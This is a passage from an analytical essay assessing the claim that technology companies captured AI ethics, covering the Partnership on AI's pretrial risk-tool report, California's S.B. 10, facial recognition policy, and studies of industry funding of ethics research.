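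Their position was close to that of a grassroots coalition against jail expansion. Its members included Black Lives Matter and Critical Resistance, a prison abolitionist group for which Ochigame had volunteered. The coalition rejected the idea that a tool could correct for bias in policing and argued that the scores would reinforce a cycle of racial profiling, detention and conviction.

Ochigame urged Ito to "quit PAI, make a public statement, and form a counter alliance". A colleague suggested giving the lab's PAI money to organisations doing better work on the subject. Ito agreed that there was a problem. In a reply to the hedge fund billionaire David Siegel about self-regulation, he complained that civil society had too little say in industry groups. He wrote that PAI would "water down stuff we try to say to prevent the use of algorithms" that did not seem to work well, such as risk scores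 for bail. But the Media Lab stayed in PAI.

Organisations could also disagree in public without leaving. On 14 December the AI Now Institute (2018), the civil rights technology group Upturn and five other organisations sent the Judicial Council comments of their own. They argued that a score can show only that a defendant resembles a group with a higher risk. Before detaining someone, a court has to ask whether detention is necessary for that particular person. AI Now and Upturn are PAI partners today, and PAI later quoted these comments in its own work.

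### What PAI published

PAI's report, published in April 2019, began as a response to S.B. 10 and grew to cover the whole country. It is almost certainly the "final version" that Ochigame quotes. The essay quotes two passages from that version. One is a sentence about experts who think courts can never justly detain people on a score alone, without an individual hearing, and the other is a list of topics from data sampling bias to post-deployment evaluation. Both appear in the announcement of the report, the Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019). The list is identical, and the sentence differs only in the position of one word.

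Ochigame called the sentence a "meek concession", but left out the one before it in the announcement. There PAI wrote that "an overwhelming majority" of the experts it consulted thought current tools were not ready for decisions to incarcerate people. The announcement also advised policymakers either to avoid the tools altogether for such decisions or to find ways to meet ten requirements, which PAI described as "largely unfulfilled":

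- **Data and predictions.** The training data must measure what the tool claims to predict, developers must measure and reduce bias, and a tool must not merge different risks, such as flight and rearrest, into one score.
- **Use by people.** Users must be able to understand the predictions, see how uncertain they are, and receive training in their limits.
- **Public control.** Policymakers must choose the goals and thresholds, outsiders must have access to the design and data, defendants must be able to challenge their scores, and governments must keep auditing the tools.

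The Partnership on AI believed that no existing tool would meet proper standards for all ten requirements. Meeting the training data requirement alone would take major new data collection. The Partnership opposed detaining anyone based on a score without a prompt individual hearing, but it accepted that using scores to help release more people automatically might be reasonable.

PAI also asked whether a government should compare a tool with perfect fairness, the most fairness the data allow, the present system, or other possible reforms. In all of PAI's discussions, participants widely preferred the comparison with other reforms. A tool that outperforms cash bail may still be worse than court date reminders, help with transport, or releasing more people.

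The report can still be read as legitimation. It sets requirements for "responsible deployment", which implies that a good enough tool could meet them. A vendor could adopt the easier ones, such as training for judges, and advertise its tool as responsible. PAI reported that many of its members feared standards designed to be easy to meet. The report was also not binding. PAI said that 30 to 40 partners had contributed but that the text did not represent the views of any particular member, and a PAI researcher declined to tell VentureBeat which organisations had taken part. Companies could therefore gain credit for the report without committing to it. InsideSources, a news site, summed it up as "Big Tech" thinking the tools were a bad idea.

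On the whole, though, the report is substantial criticism. A government that followed it in 2019 would have had to stop using all existing tools in decisions to detain people, at least until much better data existed. Upturn's Logan Koepke, whose organisation had sent its own objections to the Judicial Council, endorsed the report and said no American jurisdiction was close to meeting its requirements. Ochigame was right that PAI left open the possibility of a better tool, which the grassroots coalition did not. But the essay makes the report sound much weaker than it is.

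The emails of December 2018 are consistent with this, because they were about a draft. According to The Intercept, PAI's staff changed the text in response to criticism, so Ochigame and the other objectors may deserve some credit for the final report. If so, critics inside PAI had more influence than "no power" suggests.

PAI returned to the subject during the pandemic. In March 2020 the US attorney general told federal prisons to consider inmates' scores on PATTERN, a tool that predicts rearrest, when deciding whom to move to home confinement. Only inmates with a "minimum" score could get priority. In *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used*, a paper for PAI, Fogliato, Xiang and Chouldechova (2020) objected that the tool had not been designed for this decision and that it counted minor offences as a danger to the public. According to PAI's *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse*, an earlier version had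 given a minimum score to 7 per cent of Black men and 30 per cent of white men. Fogliato and colleagues thought PATTERN might still be useful for its original purpose, planning programmes to reduce reoffending.

### The end of S.B. 10

S.B. 10 never took effect. The bail industry, which the law would have put out of business, collected enough signatures to force a referendum, Proposition 25, which put the law on hold until the vote. In November 2020 Californians rejected the law by 56.4 per cent to 43.6 per cent, a margin of about 2.1 million votes, according to GameTimePA's *2020 California Proposition 25* (2020).

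Some civil rights groups also opposed the measure, but for very different reasons from the bail companies. Human Rights Watch (2020) and Color of Change joined a coalition that wanted to end cash bail without replacing it with risk assessments, and the president of the California NAACP signed the official argument against the measure. Other reformers supported it. Sam Lewis, the head of the Anti-Recidivism Coalition, told Bolts that he would work to improve the law afterwards, and some supporters feared that a defeat would strengthen the bail industry.

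Human Rights Watch saw the result as a sign of the reform movement's growing power. A "no" vote also kept cash bail, so it is difficult to tell how many voters were rejecting algorithms. The vote did not remove the tools. EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) pointed out that parts of the state were using them. California had already regulated them in the way Ochigame regarded as moderate. The Judicial Council of California (2019) considered S.B. 36 as a bill, and it became law that autumn. It requires agencies to check their tools' validity at least every three years and publish the results.

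### Why bail is a weak test

Ochigame concedes that none of PAI's major companies sold pretrial risk tools, because the technology was too controversial and the market too small. This makes the S.B. 10 dispute a poor test of whether companies use ethics to protect their products. PAI could condemn the tools with little harm to its corporate members, so the tough report does not refute Ochigame. The weak draft isn't strong evidence for the charge either, since the companies had no sales to protect.

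The companies might have had an indirect interest. If legislators got used to regulating AI through technical standards, they might do the same for products the companies did sell. Ochigame's colleagues seem to have worried about something like this when they wrote about industry-led regulation. The draft may also have been weak because dozens of organisations were trying to agree on it. The emails in the essay don't show which explanation is right, because they contain the objections to the draft but not how PAI wrote it.

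### Facial recognition

Facial recognition is a better test because, according to the essay, all five of PAI's founding companies operated in that market. In January 2019 a large coalition of campaign groups asked big technology companies to pledge not to sell the technology to governments. Nicole Ozer of the ACLU of California, quoted by Biometric Update, said that companies could not keep pretending that "the 'break then fix' approach works". Later that year San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed strict bans.

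Microsoft, meanwhile, was lobbying for laws that would require technical measures such as bias tests, especially in its home state of Washington. In March 2020 Washington passed a law on state and local agencies' use of facial recognition. Its sponsor, Joe Nguyen, was a state senator who also worked for Microsoft. The law required agencies to publish a report before using the technology, vendors to open their systems to independent tests for accuracy and unfair differences between groups, and humans to review important decisions. Police generally needed a warrant to use it for continuous surveillance. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the law. The ACLU of Washington had opposed it and wanted a moratorium instead.

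This is the best evidence for Ochigame's view of what companies want from legislators. Microsoft sold facial recognition, faced demands for bans, and supported a law under which agencies could keep buying it. One of the law's main safeguards, bias testing, came from fairness research, though the warrant requirement also limits what police may do with the product. The episode does not establish that this research prevented a ban. That would require evidence that Washington's legislators were ready to pass one and changed their minds because bias tests were available.

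The Partnership on AI (PAI) was much more cautious on facial recognition than it had been on bail. In February 2020 it published *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems*, which explains how the technology works and suggests questions for policymakers to ask. PAI presented the paper as a common vocabulary for debate. The paper proposes no limits on the technology, and PAI took no position on whether anyone should use it. Several of its members, including the ACLU, had led or supported bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known vendors.

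Ochigame's argument would predict this contrast, since PAI was strict about a product its big member companies did not sell and neutral about one they did. Its executive director, Terah Lyons, gave a different explanation, telling VentureBeat (2020) that PAI chose case by case, according to where it could have the most impact. Facial recognition is also a broader subject than pretrial detention, since it includes unlocking a phone. But PAI could have dealt with police use alone, as it had dealt mainly with pretrial uses of risk scores. Two cases are too few to prove that sales explain the difference, but they make it reasonable to suspect so.

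Access Now, an international digital rights group that had praised the February paper as an important contribution, resigned from PAI in October 2020 after about a year as a member. Its resignation letter said that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in PAI and that Access Now had not found that PAI had changed member companies' attitudes. The group wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and did not expect PAI's work to fit that position. Lyons replied that changing industry practice takes time and that PAI had run programmes for only two years. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's part in a contest to detect deepfakes as an early result, but would not name the companies that had changed their practice on fairness.

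### Who pays for PAI and who belongs to it

PAI's formal rules give nonprofits more weight than the Media Lab emails suggest. According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, companies and nonprofits must have equal numbers of board seats, and directors do not decide the findings of individual projects. But PAI started with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, and every company that joins pays an annual contribution. Companies cannot earmark their main contributions for particular projects, but they can stop paying, and equal board seats don't remove that pressure.

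Companies supplied 53 per cent of the Partnership on AI's (PAI's) revenue and philanthropy 47 per cent, according to its review of 2025. Its listed partners include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also the ACLU, AI Now, Upturn and the MIT Media Lab, which Ochigame had wanted to leave PAI. Access Now, Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020 but are not listed. The list does not include reasons, so their absence is not evidence that they resigned in protest. In May 2026 PAI received another $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders (Partnership on AI, 2026).

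### The companies' pause on police sales

In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, three companies went further than PAI ever had. IBM told Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its Rekognition software. Microsoft also suspended sales of the technology to American police. Isedua Oribhabor of Access Now, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, attributed Amazon's decision to years of pressure from campaigners and investors.

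The pauses fit poorly with the claim that companies offer only technical adjustments, because pausing meant giving up sales. They fit better with the claim that companies prefer voluntary measures to restrictive law, since a company can end its own pause whenever it likes but cannot end a city's ban. Microsoft's ethical principles do not explain the timing of its pause, since the company had published them in January 2018, more than two years earlier.

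Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft had promised to wait for a national law grounded in human rights, but Congress had not passed one by early 2025. That left most limits on police use to states, cities and the companies themselves.

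## How supporters, critics and later researchers answered

Ochigame's essay started an argument among the people it described, and the first replies appeared on Twitter before the end of 2019. Green collected several of them. Safiya Noble, who had written a book on racism in search engines, called the essay "All the way correct and worth the time to read". Lilly Irani, a scholar of technology and labour, wrote that "AI ethics is not a movement". The sociologist Ruha Benjamin wrote that "many of us do not frame our work as 'ethical AI'". Neither Irani nor Benjamin regarded their own criticism of the technology industry as part of what Ochigame was attacking.

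Critics included Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher at the MIT Media Lab; Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT; and the designer Caroline Sinders. According to Green's summary, they thought Ochigame had oversimplified the story and overlooked many of the people behind tech ethics. They saw the movement as including scholars and activists who exposed and resisted harm.

### Two meanings of "AI ethics"

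Green thought the two sides meant different things by the field's name. Some people use it for the whole debate about technology's effects on society, and others for the narrower, mostly industry-led efforts that carry the label. They are easy to confuse because, Green wrote, "ethics" can refer in practice to moral justice, corporate values, legal risk or compliance. An activist and a company lawyer can therefore both call for more ethics and want opposite things.

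Ochigame mostly used "ethical AI" in the narrow sense, which makes the claim that a corporate lobby created it almost a tautology. The claim is more informative if the term also covers university institutes and conferences, but then it includes many of the industry's critics. Green found the boundary hard to maintain because scholars who dislike the label are often grouped under it anyway, or accept it to get grants. Even the MIT-Harvard fund had paid for work as critical as "Interventions over Predictions".

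Green firmly agreed with Ochigame about the companies, and he cited evidence of intent that does not depend on the Media Lab. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, who had studied people working on ethics in Silicon Valley, reported that speakers at ethics events routinely described ethics as "a form of self-regulation necessary to stave off increased governmental regulation". This is closer to an admission of motive than most of what Ochigame quoted. The source is awkward for Ochigame's essay, however, because boyd, a Microsoft researcher, founded Data & Society, one of the institutes the essay listed for its industry ties.

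Green also offered a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists who feared public control of genetic engineering met at Asilomar in California. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the participants treated what remained as a technical problem that only biologists could judge. Green thought companies did the same when they turned a moral dispute into a question of software design, which requires control of the agenda but no lying.

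### The field before 2016

People criticised computing on moral grounds long before the companies took an interest. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, point to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had helped to automate American banking. In 1976 he argued that computers had strengthened existing institutions by offering technical solutions in place of social change, an argument similar to Ochigame's complaint about bias fixes. Peter Asaro, a media scholar and campaigner against autonomous weapons, described other roots in an essay excerpted by Public Seminar. Philosophers had asked whether a machine could make moral decisions, and software engineers had developed rules for systems whose failure could kill people, such as flight controls.

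The study of unfair algorithms is newer, but it too began before the companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. Phan and colleagues trace it to the fairness paper that Dwork and her co-authors released in 2011 and published in 2012. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney of Harvard published a study of racial discrimination in online advertising, and New York University held a conference on governing algorithms. In 2014 American civil rights groups issued principles for the use of big data, and a White House report warned that it could lead to discrimination. The same year, computer scientists held a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning (FATML). Moritz Hardt, one of Dwork's co-authors, was an early organiser. The workshop led to a larger conference, FAT*, which began in 2018 and is now called FAccT.

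Before 2016 there were already conferences, a campaign by civil rights groups and a government report, as well as the handful of papers that Ochigame acknowledged, so the lobby did not create the field.

A weaker version of the claim, that industry enlarged and steered a field it had not started, holds up better. Industry was involved early, since Microsoft employed both Dwork when she worked on fairness and Kate Crawford when she wrote an influential 2013 article on bias in big data. Money and attention then grew together. FAT* published about 16 papers in 2018 and FAccT about 80 in 2021, and technology companies sponsored the conference throughout. But foundations sponsored it too, and the scandals of 2018 would have drawn researchers to the subject anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the growth the companies caused. Whether they steered the field depends on what researchers published.

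### Ethics bashing

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti worried that critics of ethics washing were rejecting too much. She agreed that companies were using the word "ethics" to fight regulation, but thought their critics had slipped into "ethics bashing". She defined this as trivialising moral philosophy by treating it as a set of ready-made structures, such as ethics boards, self-governance schemes and stakeholder groups. Someone who thinks ethics is just an ethics board will naturally conclude that ethics is useless.

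Bietti dated her draft 1 December 2019, nearly three weeks before Ochigame's essay appeared, so she was not replying to it. Her objection also doesn't fit the essay very well. Ochigame complained that the companies' money was "incompatible with an honest exploration of ethics", which implies that an honest exploration is possible, and the essay's case against jailing people based on a score is a moral argument. Her objection better fits some later slogans, such as the claim that AI ethics is useless.

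One reply to Bietti is that moral philosophy and corporate ethics programmes are separate, so criticising the programmes does not undermine philosophy. Green accepted the distinction but warned that philosophers who defend "ethics" in general may lend respectability to a company's programme, and that critics who give up the word to companies lose a useful tool for criticising them. The two are also less separate in practice, because companies hire philosophers.

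*From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), a post on the blog Biopolitical Philosophy, claims that companies typically hire AI ethicists to rubber-stamp their projects. The post relies largely on companies' commercial motives, which make the claim plausible but cannot show what any particular ethicist did. Harcourt, interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, raised a different worry in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026). He argued that criticism of AI can become a way to avoid responsibility for the values and behaviour that the systems take from people. He may be right, but his argument does not answer Ochigame's charge about lobbying.

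### The 2022 reprint

Phan and colleagues reprinted Ochigame's essay in *Economies of Virtue*, calling it "a stunning example of speaking out". To illustrate the pressure on scholars to look for outside money, they noted in their introduction that Australia's most prestigious government grant for early-career researchers had an average success rate of 17 per cent. They also conceded that industry support had "enabled a great deal of high quality, independent scholarship", a point Ochigame said little about.

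The editors' main theoretical claim is that ethics has become a commodity. Researchers gain grants and status from work on AI ethics, universities gain income and prestige, and companies gain a better reputation. They argued that this exchange lasts only while the research has little effect on the company's business. Their example was Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Google objected to a paper the two had co-written about the harms of large language models and, according to Green, tried to force them to retract it. Both lost their jobs. Journalists then found that Google had told researchers working on sensitive topics to "strike a positive tone".

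This is direct evidence of a company trying to control what ethics researchers published. But these researchers were Google's own employees, and a company can supervise its employees far more closely than a professor with a grant. To study company influence in universities, researchers first had to find out who funded whom.

### Who pays the professors

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched websites and CVs for evidence that tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received funding from 14 companies, including Google, Amazon, Uber and OpenAI. They counted direct funding (grants and awards) and a broader category that also included funding during graduate study and any past job, internship or consultancy. Their percentages cover only professors whose funding they could establish.

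| Group | Direct funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with at least one AI ethics paper | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

In the 97 per cent figure, even a summer internship years earlier counts as a tie, and a single paper on ethics or fairness between 2015 and April 2020 was enough to put a professor in the last row. Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish the funding of another 16 ethics researchers. If none of them had any tie, the shares would fall to 39 per cent for direct funding and 65 per cent for any tie.

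The companies had directly funded the same share of AI professors who had written about ethics as of AI professors in general. This is the most telling comparison for Ochigame's argument, because one might expect a gap if the companies had been buying ethics research in particular. The figures seem to fit better with an industry that pays for AI research of every kind, although a count of professors doesn't show the size of the grants or what the companies hoped to get from them.

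In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies with the tobacco industry, which funded research for decades to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists. They did not claim that technology companies set out to distort research. Historians know what tobacco companies intended because lawsuits made their internal papers public, but nobody had obtained comparable papers from the technology industry. Some of the paper's evidence, including the remarks about PAI and the story about Schmidt, comes from Ochigame's essay, so that evidence does not independently confirm the essay.

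They also examined 17 commentaries on the social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science*, and found that ten (59 per cent) had at least one author with a past or present tie to the companies. The sample is very small, and this figure also measures only ties.

### Conflicts of interest at FAccT

In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) considered how a corporate tie might affect research by examining a paper that FAccT had published the year before. For that paper, researchers at Northeastern University had audited software from Pymetrics, a company that gives job applicants a series of tasks and scores how closely they resemble an employer's successful staff. The auditors found that the software met the four-fifths rule, an American hiring guideline that treats a selection process as suspect if the success rate of any race, sex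 or ethnic group is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's.

Pymetrics had funded the researchers and set the scope of the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The lead author sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. The authors disclosed the funding and the limits on the audit. Young and colleagues objected that nobody would likely have submitted the paper if the software had failed, and that the auditors had accepted a narrow legal threshold as their definition of fairness. They did not show that the result was wrong.

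They also complained that Pymetrics used its acceptance at FAccT to advertise the software as "independently audited". But the company post they cite dates from May 2020, before the 2021 conference, so it cannot show that FAccT helped the marketing. The rest of the case persuasively shows how a sponsor can narrow a study without falsifying anything. But it is one case, chosen because it looked bad, so it doesn't show how common such arrangements are.

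Young and colleagues went on to argue that corporate involvement left little room for criticism at FAccT. At least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology firms, and its sponsors in 2021 included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI, alongside several foundations. Yet in 2022 FAccT published both their attack on it and the study by Birhane and colleagues, and introduced more detailed funding disclosures. Sponsorship evidently did not silence critics, though it may have subtly influenced what others chose to study.

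### What ethics researchers wrote about

Birhane and colleagues analysed 526 papers from FAccT and its sister conference AIES, nearly everything the two published between 2018 and 2021. They read each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion, and two people independently coded 91 per cent of the papers. They recorded whether a paper dealt with actual uses of technology or particular groups of people, and how seriously it treated the unequal harm algorithms can do.

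Fifty-two per cent of the papers were concrete in this sense. Forty per cent did not mention harm to anyone, and another 31 per cent mentioned unequal harm only in passing. Many papers used data on COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, to demonstrate a method for making predictions fairer. Most of these did not examine how police come to arrest some groups more than others, or whether better scores would help the people scored.

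The study by Birhane and colleagues is the best support for Ochigame's description of the field's content. It shows many researchers improving a tool without asking whether anyone should use it, as the essay charged. But Birhane and colleagues did not record who paid for each paper, so they could not compare industry-funded work with the rest. They also did not code papers by the kind of law each paper favoured. Computer scientists may prefer mathematical problems because they are trained to solve them.

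The trend is also more encouraging than the totals. The share of papers that mentioned no harm fell from 61 per cent in 2018 to 29 per cent in 2021, while the share that engaged substantially with unequal harm rose from 12 to 37 per cent. If sponsors were trying to steer the two conferences towards harmless topics, they had little success.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has taken up the idea that companies can shape a field by choosing whom to support. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "industrial selection". When honest scientists disagree about the cause of a problem, a company can fund those who blame something other than its product. Those scientists then publish more, win promotion and train more students, so the field shifts in the company's favour even though nobody has changed their mind or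 altered a result. Coca-Cola, for example, funded research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise, which is real, but studying it draws attention away from sugar.

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for industry ties in 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 per cent, at least one author had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recently enough that the journal's rules called for disclosure. Only 20 per cent of the articles revealed an industry tie to readers. The true share with ties is probably higher than 49 per cent, because public records are incomplete. When the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records had captured only 14 per cent of the years in which companies had funded those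 editors.

They also found that industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. In three other areas, including mental health, ties were about as common as in the whole sample. The pattern fits industrial selection, since research on users' mistakes threatens a platform less than research on its design. It could also arise if companies share data more readily for some topics, or if scholars who distrust the platforms both avoid their money and study their design. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues say they cannot determine the cause. Their study covers research on social media, not AI ethics.

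The industry's share of AI research as a whole depends heavily on what counts as a tie to industry. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used a strict measure, counting only the funders that authors thanked in their papers. They covered about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, not including FAccT or AIES. The industry-funded share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022, when their data end. Between 2018 and 2022, public and nonprofit funders supported about five times as many papers as industry did. But 12 per cent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of those with other funders. This gap may reflect industry's influence, but also better computers or stronger researchers.

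Counting authors' employers gives a larger figure. According to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), about 28 per cent of papers on language processing had an author from industry, and the field's main association did not require conflict-of-interest statements. Missing disclosures matter most when researchers advise governments. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a 2024 article on AI policymaking that did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice-president of AI research.

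None of these counts isolates the effect of industry money on what researchers conclude. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research* proposes a better design: comparing the same researchers' work before and after they join industry. Comparing ethics researchers' work before and after they receive a company grant would test Ochigame's claim more directly than another count of ties.

### OpenAI and the language of safety

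Critics now apply the charge of ethics washing to the companies that build the most advanced AI models, although they talk more about safety than ethics. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo collected 424 articles that OpenAI posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 (3.8 per cent) contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it just once. The article with the most mentions announced a new compliance chief whose previous job title, at Uber, included "ethics". In 2024 OpenAI's articles mentioned ethics seven times, risk 386 times and safety 687 times. Ethics was more common in OpenAI's research publications, appearing in 31 of 180.

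Raw counts like these can mislead because they rise when a company publishes more and because words have several meanings. Mentions of "policy" peaked in 2017, for example, but in that year's articles the word mostly referred to the rule a program uses to choose its next action. The contrast between ethics and safety is too large for such problems to explain.

Wilfley and colleagues report "significant ethics washing", a strange description of a company that hardly used the word "ethics". They worry that talk of safety and risk gives authority to technical staff and pushes questions of justice aside. That concern could support a version of Ochigame's charge in which safety plays the role that ethics played in 2018. Asaro similarly called the focus on distant dangers, such as AI ending civilisation, a form of ethics washing, because it leaves companies' current business alone.

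The revised charge needs the same proof about regulation and conduct as the original. Wilfley and colleagues studied the company's words and leave it to future research to compare them with its technical practice and with regulation.
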